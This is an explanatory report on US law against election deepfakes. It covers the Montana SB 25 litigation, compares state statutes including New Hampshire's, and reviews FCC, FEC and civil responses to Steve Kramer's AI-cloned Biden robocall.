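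Montana passed a disclosure law, Senate Bill 25, in 2025. It covers deepfakes of candidates or parties in the 60 days before voting starts, if their makers intended to injure the subject's reputation or "otherwise deceive a voter". The law exempts satire and parody, without defining them, and anything that carries a label with the state's prescribed wording. Candidates can sue for up to $10,000 without proving any loss. They can also complain to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, which can lead to civil penalties and eventually to prosecution.

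Three candidates complained. The Daily Montanan's *Conservative public interest firm joins AI free speech election lawsuit* names two of them as Eric Albus, a sitting Republican legislator, and Jennifer Carlson, a former one. After the commissioner, Chris Gallus, told the committee that his office was investigating, Bartel and the committee sued on May 6, 2026. They said they wanted to send similar mailers before the November election but feared punishment.

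On August 20, the day before the hearing, Gallus told the court that the images were satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) presented this as an attempt to avoid a ruling. The institute represents Bartel, so it had reason to present it that way, but the dates support its objection to the delay. Carlson had complained on April 20, so it took four months for the mailers, which included a joke about an arm and a leg, to be cleared under the satire exemption. By then the primary was over.

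The law's sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, defended it on simpler grounds. "It just requires disclosure," she said in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). But on September 16, Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order based on which side is likely to win. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that Gallus's promise to dismiss the complaints did not end the dispute, because the plaintiffs still had grounds to fear enforcement. She also found that the law was content-based and viewpoint-based, and that it was not narrowly tailored to the compelling interest of protecting elections.

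Watters limited the order's protection to Bartel and the committee, relying on *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit. The ruling allowed Bartel's planned advertisements for the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). Anyone else in Montana who sent out the same gas-pump image would have had to rely on the satire exemption.

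### How New Hampshire's law compares

The four statutes differ in what a state or a plaintiff must prove and in what a label achieves.

| | State of mind | Harm or purpose | Effect of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (AB 2839) | Knowledge and malice | Likely harm to a candidate or to confidence in the election | Protects only some speakers, such as candidates depicting themselves |
| Hawaii (Act 191) | Recklessness | Risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Makes the deepfake lawful |
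| Montana (SB 25) | Knew or should have known | Intent to injure a reputation or deceive a voter | Makes the deepfake lawful |
| New Hampshire (RSA 664:14-c) | Knew or should have known | None | Makes the deepfake lawful |

New Hampshire's law avoids some of the faults the judges found. It treats flattering and damaging deepfakes alike, so the charge of viewpoint discrimination is much weaker. It exempts satire without requiring a label, and only the candidate or official depicted can sue. It also does not require speakers to estimate the risk of changing someone's vote, as Hawaii's law did.

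New Hampshire's law is still content-based, because it singles out messages about candidates, election officials and parties. A judge who followed the three rulings would therefore apply strict scrutiny and ask why the state could not rely on narrower or older laws. The prescribed label would also be a problem, because its required size in a video matches Hawaii's and reading it twice would take up a good part of a short phone call. Monforton and Schulman criticise Montana's "should have known" standard, which New Hampshire shares, because it punishes mere negligence.

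New Hampshire's statute does not require that a deepfake harm a candidate, which could help or hurt the state in a First Amendment challenge. A statute that covered only damaging deepfakes would favour one viewpoint. New Hampshire's avoids this by covering all deepfakes, but that includes harmless ones, such as an unlabeled clip that makes a candidate appear to greet voters in fluent French. Legislators could avoid both problems by requiring proof that a deepfake deceived people about something that matters to their vote, but such a law would be harder to enforce.

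None of the three rulings binds a court in New Hampshire, because they come from federal district courts in western states. In July 2026, Monforton and Schulman could cite only the California and Hawaii decisions on the constitutional question. The plaintiffs were satirists and a pamphleteer, whose work is far more sympathetic than a cloned voice telling people to save their vote. A judge faced with someone like Kramer could still find New Hampshire's law too broad, but would have to explain what else the state should have done in the two days before the primary.

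### The 2026 midterms

Unlabeled AI advertising was common in the 2026 campaign. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, with nearly $80 million spent on them. About seven in ten carried no disclosure, the Kansas Press Association reported. By October 11, the project had found 220 videos, more than 70 percent of them without an AI disclosure, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026).

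The Wesleyan figures do not measure how many campaigns broke the law. They include advertisements that used AI without imitating anyone, for example to make background scenes. Some states also have no election deepfake law, and others exclude federal candidates, exempt satire or regulate only the weeks before an election. In Massachusetts, a Republican candidate's Instagram advertisement used an AI clone of Governor Maura Healey's voice. Curi and Deehan reported that the state had no election deepfake law because two bills that its House passed in February were still waiting in the Senate. To estimate compliance, a researcher would have to check each video against the law of the state where it ran.

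Evidence on enforcement is even more limited. The Montana complaints are the best-documented enforcement attempt of the 2026 campaign. The commissioner sided with the accused, and a judge restrained the state.

Campaigns also have a reason to leave labels off, because a label may hurt the campaign that uses it, according to Kuckuk's (2025) testimony to Vermont legislators for NCSL. Kuckuk also called the research on whether labels work unclear and their effects small. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, described by the Kansas Press Association, warning labels on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the claims, but labels that only identified an image as AI-generated barely changed how willing people were to share it. Whether labels work also matters in court, because a state that forces people to print a label must show that the label does some good.

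### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws but has not done so. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI models until the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it, according to Ballotpedia. The ban was not aimed at election deepfakes, but if read broadly, it could have covered laws like New Hampshire's, which apply only to messages made with AI. It would have been less likely to cover the state's voter suppression and impersonation statutes, which apply regardless of the technology used. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Private plaintiffs, not the federal government, brought the cases in California, Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana.

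## Federal regulators, and whether older laws are enough

The only known government penalties for the Kramer robocall came from the FCC, which relied on phone laws that mention neither AI nor elections. It fined Kramer $6 million and settled with the carrier Lingo Telecom for $1 million. The FCC also proposed a rule on AI in political advertisements, but it would not have covered phone calls. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, decided not to write a rule.

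### Penalties under existing phone law

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". It bans most such calls to cellphones unless the recipient has agreed to them. On February 8, 2024, eighteen days after Kramer's call, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial". According to Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024), this gave state attorneys general more authority to pursue voice-cloning scams. The ruling made little difference to Kramer's legal position, because his message was also prerecorded and the Act covers either kind of voice.

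The FCC fined Kramer under a different statute, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. The act forbids causing a caller ID service to transmit misleading or inaccurate information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A violation does not depend on what the caller says, although the FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of intent.

This statute avoided most of the problems that prosecutors later faced at trial. The FCC's rule covers people who cause false caller ID "directly, or indirectly", so it applied to Kramer even though he had left the dialling to others. It also applied whether or not Biden was a candidate. To establish intent to defraud, the FCC had to show a false statement of a material fact, knowledge that it was false and an intent to deceive, but not that any voter had relied on the statement. The FCC also found that Kramer had meant to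 harm Kathy Sullivan by exposing her to "a stream of pointless callbacks", a finding that would hold up even if the primary had been a straw poll.

To set the amount, investigators verified 3,000 of the 9,581 calls. The FCC charged $1,000 for each of those and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Kramer confirmed by email in May 2024 that he had received the proposed fine, but he offered no defence, so the detailed findings against him went uncontested. On September 26 the commissioners imposed the fine in full, with one dissent.

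Lingo's offence also had nothing to do with AI. The company had given the calls the highest level of caller ID attestation, a carrier's assurance that the caller is entitled to use the number. Nextgov explained that this made other carriers less likely to identify the calls as fake. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine and settled in August 2024 for $1 million, with Lingo also agreeing to stricter checks on its customers and on caller ID.

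Much earlier, on February 6, the FCC had ordered Lingo to stop carrying unlawful robocalls and told all other American phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if it did not act within 48 hours. This was probably a more serious threat than the fine, because a carrier cannot stay in business if no other company accepts its calls.

Kramer's fine appears to be unpaid. CyberScoop reported that he had 30 days to pay before the Justice Department took over collection. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC chair, warned robocallers that "we will find you, and you will pay", according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Levies $6 Million Fine Against Biden Robocaller* (2024). But Kramer said he would not pay, and no report of a payment or a collection suit has come to light. The department does sometimes sue, as it did against a white supremacist in Montana who had not paid his fine (Law360,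 *DOJ Sues To Collect FCC's $9.9M Fine From Racist Robocaller*).

### The proposed rule on political advertisements

The FCC's new rule never got beyond a notice of proposed rulemaking, a nonbinding document in which a federal agency proposes a rule and asks for comment. The commissioners approved the notice 3–2 along party lines on July 10, 2024.

Under the proposal, broadcasters, cable operators and satellite television and radio providers would ask advertisers whether a political advertisement contained AI-generated content. If it did, they would disclose this on air and in their political files, the public records they keep of political advertising. The rule would cover advertisements about issues as well as candidates, in state as well as federal races. The FCC's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Unveils First Step in New AI Transparency Effort* (2024) stressed that the rule would not ban anything.

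None of this would have applied to Kramer. His recording went from a calling company to a phone carrier, and the proposal, as summarized in the Federal Register (2024), places no duty on either. The FCC addressed AI-generated robocalls in a separate proposal, according to the law firm Akin Gump in *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*.

Brendan Carr, then the senior Republican commissioner, thought the FCC had no power to adopt the advertising rule. He argued in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024) that Congress had given the FEC exclusive authority over the campaign finance statute, including its disclosure requirements for political advertisements. The FEC's Republican chair, Sean Cooksey, agreed and warned that the rule would "sow chaos among political campaigns". According to Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political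 Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote*, Rosenworcel replied that the FEC regulates only federal candidates and has no power over state and local races or independent issue campaigns. The FEC's Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, disagreed with Cooksey and supported the proposal.

Carr's practical objections were harder to answer. The same advertisement would carry a notice on television but not on a streaming service, and viewers might take the missing notice as a sign that the online version was real. The proposed definition of AI-generated content covered any depiction of a person or event made with "computational technology", which could include ordinary computer graphics. Carr predicted that lawyers would tell clients to label everything. Federal law forbids broadcasters from censoring candidates' advertisements, so it was unclear what a station should do if a candidate refused to disclose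 the use of AI.

In October 2024, Carr said he did not expect a rule before that year's election, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election* (2024). He now chairs the FCC, which does not appear to have issued a final rule. One seems very unlikely while he is chair, because he called the proposal unlawful.

On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political organisations call cellphones with artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Its president, David McIntosh, argued that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much protection as a delivery update. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that a waiver could weaken a major deterrent, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Token Runner's *Robocalls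 Before the Midterms* (2026) reports that an FCC spokesperson told Reuters there were "zero plans" to act on the request, and the FCC had issued no order by October 28. A waiver would not legalise caller ID spoofing, but it would remove one of the main federal obstacles to a cloned-voice call from a genuine number.

### The FEC and fraudulent misrepresentation

The FEC was considering deepfakes before the robocall. On July 13, 2023, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned it to clarify that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign messages. Axios (2024) reported that Cooksey moved to close the petition in August 2024, confident that he had the votes. In September, the FEC declined to start a rulemaking and instead issued an interpretive rule, which states how an agency reads existing law and creates no new duty.

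The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) describes the statute, 52 U.S.C. 30124, as "technology neutral", meaning that it applies whether someone commits the fraud with AI, a forged signature or a false statement. The rule took effect on September 26, the day the FCC fined Kramer.

The statute contains two prohibitions, and Kramer probably violated neither. One bars federal candidates and their agents from fraudulently presenting themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The robocall closely fits the prohibited conduct, because Kramer made Biden appear to be speaking and discouraged the voters whose write-ins Biden needed. But Kramer was not a candidate, so the prohibition could cover him only as an agent of Biden's rival Dean Phillips. Kramer told an interviewer that the Phillips campaign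 "had no idea" about the call. Without evidence to the contrary, his contract to get Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania does not make him Phillips's agent for a robocall in New Hampshire.

The other prohibition applies to anyone, but only if they pretend to act for a candidate or party in order to solicit contributions. Kramer's script asked Democrats for their help in November but never asked for money. The prohibitions therefore cover cloning a president's voice to raise money more clearly than cloning it to keep people from voting.

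A bigger problem is that the statute is about who is speaking, while many political deepfakes falsify what an opponent said. The Express Tribune reported that in the 2026 Georgia Senate race, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman, made a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram. A campaign that puts its own name on such a video can argue that it is not pretending to act for its opponent. A video made with a hired actor would raise the same question, so reading the statute as technology neutral does not resolve it.

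When Kramer went on trial in June 2025, the FEC also could not open an investigation or impose a penalty, because departures had left it with fewer than the four commissioners it needs to do either.

### The League of Women Voters' lawsuit

Private plaintiffs obtained the only court judgment against Kramer. In March 2024, three voters and the national and New Hampshire branches of the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting rights group, sued Kramer, Lingo, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting in federal court. The companies settled in 2025 through a consent judgment, which Token Runner dates to May 29. Kramer never appeared in court, and the court entered a default judgment against him in November 2025.

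According to the League of Women Voters, the plaintiffs won on all four claims under the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws on political messages. The court awarded damages to the three voters. It also permanently barred Kramer from deceptive robocall campaigns that intimidate, threaten or coerce voters in any US election, and from political robocalls that use AI to make misrepresentations.

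The ruling is a weaker precedent than the League suggested when it called it "critical". It was a default judgment, in which a court generally accepts the plaintiffs' factual allegations because the defendant has not disputed them. The Voting Rights Act claim was the most open to argument. The plaintiffs described the message as intimidating, but Kramer's script threatened nobody, and a defendant who contested the case could argue that misleading voters is different from intimidating them. The injunction matters more in practice, because Kramer would risk contempt of court if he made another such call.

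The two state laws were most likely RSA 664:14-a and RSA 664:14-b, New Hampshire's rules on prerecorded and spoofed campaign calls. Both carry civil penalties of $5,000 per violation. If each of the 9,581 calls counted as a separate violation, the total would be almost $48 million, about eight times the FCC's fine. RSA 664:14-b also fits the robocall more closely than the statutes the jury considered, and a civil case under it would have required less proof. The attorney general instead focused on the criminal charges, which could have led to prison.

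### What each route cost, and how quickly

| Action | Target | Result | Time after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC cease-and-desist letter | Lingo | Threat of losing access to other carriers | 16 days |
| FCC settlement | Lingo | $1 million and stricter checks | 7 months |
| FCC fine | Kramer | $6 million, apparently unpaid | 8 months |
| Civil suit, settlement | Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting | Consent judgment | 16 months |
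| State prosecution | Kramer | Acquittal | Almost 17 months |
| Civil suit, default judgment | Kramer | Damages and a permanent injunction | 22 months |

Existing law worked faster and more reliably against the companies than against Kramer. Lingo needed the FCC's goodwill and other carriers' cooperation to stay in business, so it had good reason to settle. Kramer could ignore both the FCC and the federal court. He could not ignore the criminal prosecution, which must have caused him a great deal of worry and legal work, but he was acquitted.

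None of these measures came in time to protect the primary. The quickest took 16 days, and the polls opened less than two days after the call. Their value for elections is therefore in discouraging similar calls in the future.

Earlier penalties against other political robocallers did not deter Kramer. In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. They faced criminal charges, and in 2023 the FCC fined them about $5 million. The law firm Perkins Coie also lists a $10 million fine in 2020 against another political robocaller, Kenneth Moser. Kramer, a veteran consultant who described himself as knowledgeable about everything going on in politics, may well have known about these cases.

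According to Carpenter, Kramer also thought that nobody could trace a spoofed call. If so, a harsher penalty would have made little difference, because he did not expect to be caught. If he was telling the truth about wanting to warn the country, he was willing to accept punishment, and a new deepfake law would not have stopped him either. One case cannot show how many other consultants considered a similar call and decided against it, but this one suggests that faster tracing and stricter checks by carriers would deter more people than longer prison sentences.

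### Whether the law needs to mention AI

Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue for technology-neutral laws in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*. They argue that a narrow definition of AI lets people evade the law by switching tools, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. They would instead punish specific deceptions, such as lies about when and how to vote, impersonation of candidates or officials, fabricated endorsements and hiding who paid for a message. The speaker would have to know the statement was false and intend to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The rules would apply shortly before an election, mainly to campaigns, political committees and paid consultants, and would protect satire. Such laws resemble the fraud and impersonation laws that courts have long accepted, so they are more likely to survive the First Amendment challenges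 that defeated California's and Hawaii's deepfake laws.

Gardner and Cleland want new laws about conduct, so they are not quite claiming that current law is enough. They acknowledge that state laws are uneven and that many political lies are legal. They also note that federal prosecutors have used a Reconstruction-era conspiracy statute against voter deception, but that an appeals court overturned a prominent conviction in 2025 because the government had not proved a conspiracy. That statute would be hard to use against Kramer, who said he acted alone.

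Their proposal would cover Kramer's robocall through its impersonation rule. The rule they use as an illustration, against giving voters the wrong election date, would not apply because Kramer gave the right one. "Intent to deceive voters" would be easier to prove than an intent to keep them at home, because even if Kramer meant the call as a warning, he meant listeners to believe that they were hearing Biden.

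Supporters of AI-specific laws doubt that older statutes are enough. Public Citizen backed both the FEC petition and the FCC's advertising rule. Its organiser Ilana Beller told Biometric Update in 2026 that state legislators were leading the effort to protect voters from deceptive AI. Nick Penniman, head of the campaign reform group Issue One, called the FCC's February 2024 ruling "a positive step, but it's not enough" and asked Congress to act. Senators Jeff Merkley and Alex Padilla have reintroduced a bill to ban false AI-generated election content intended to suppress votes, according to *Merkley, Padilla Lead Effort to Fight Back Against Voter Suppression*, from Merkley's office. As described, the bill would mean prosecutors still face the problem of proving what someone like Kramer intended.

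The best evidence for their side is how much the FCC's case depended on Kramer's methods. The FCC fined him $6 million for displaying a false number on caller ID. If he had used his own number, the Truth in Caller ID Act would not have applied, and if he had posted the recording on social media, neither phone statute would have applied. The technology-neutral list also has gaps. Gardner and Cleland report that during California's June 2026 primary, people used AI to alter ballot-counting footage to support claims of fraud. Such a video need not impersonate anyone, fake an endorsement or misstate how to vote, so it could fall outside every category on the list. A new rule against fabricated evidence of election fraud could fill that gap, but it would not have to be limited to AI.

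The acquittal is weak evidence that New Hampshire needed a law about AI. The defence could have made the same arguments about the straw poll and Biden's candidacy if Kramer had hired a human mimic. AI did make the call cheap and quick to produce, which is a reason to expect more such calls.

The legislature could remove them with small amendments to the two statutes. The suppression law could state that it covers any primary the state conducts, whatever a party does with the delegates. The impersonation law could define "candidate" to include people seeking office through write-in votes, and could cover anyone who arranges a call in which the speaker falsely claims or appears to be a candidate. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a jury that the caller had acted knowingly and, for the felony, that he had tried to stop someone from voting.
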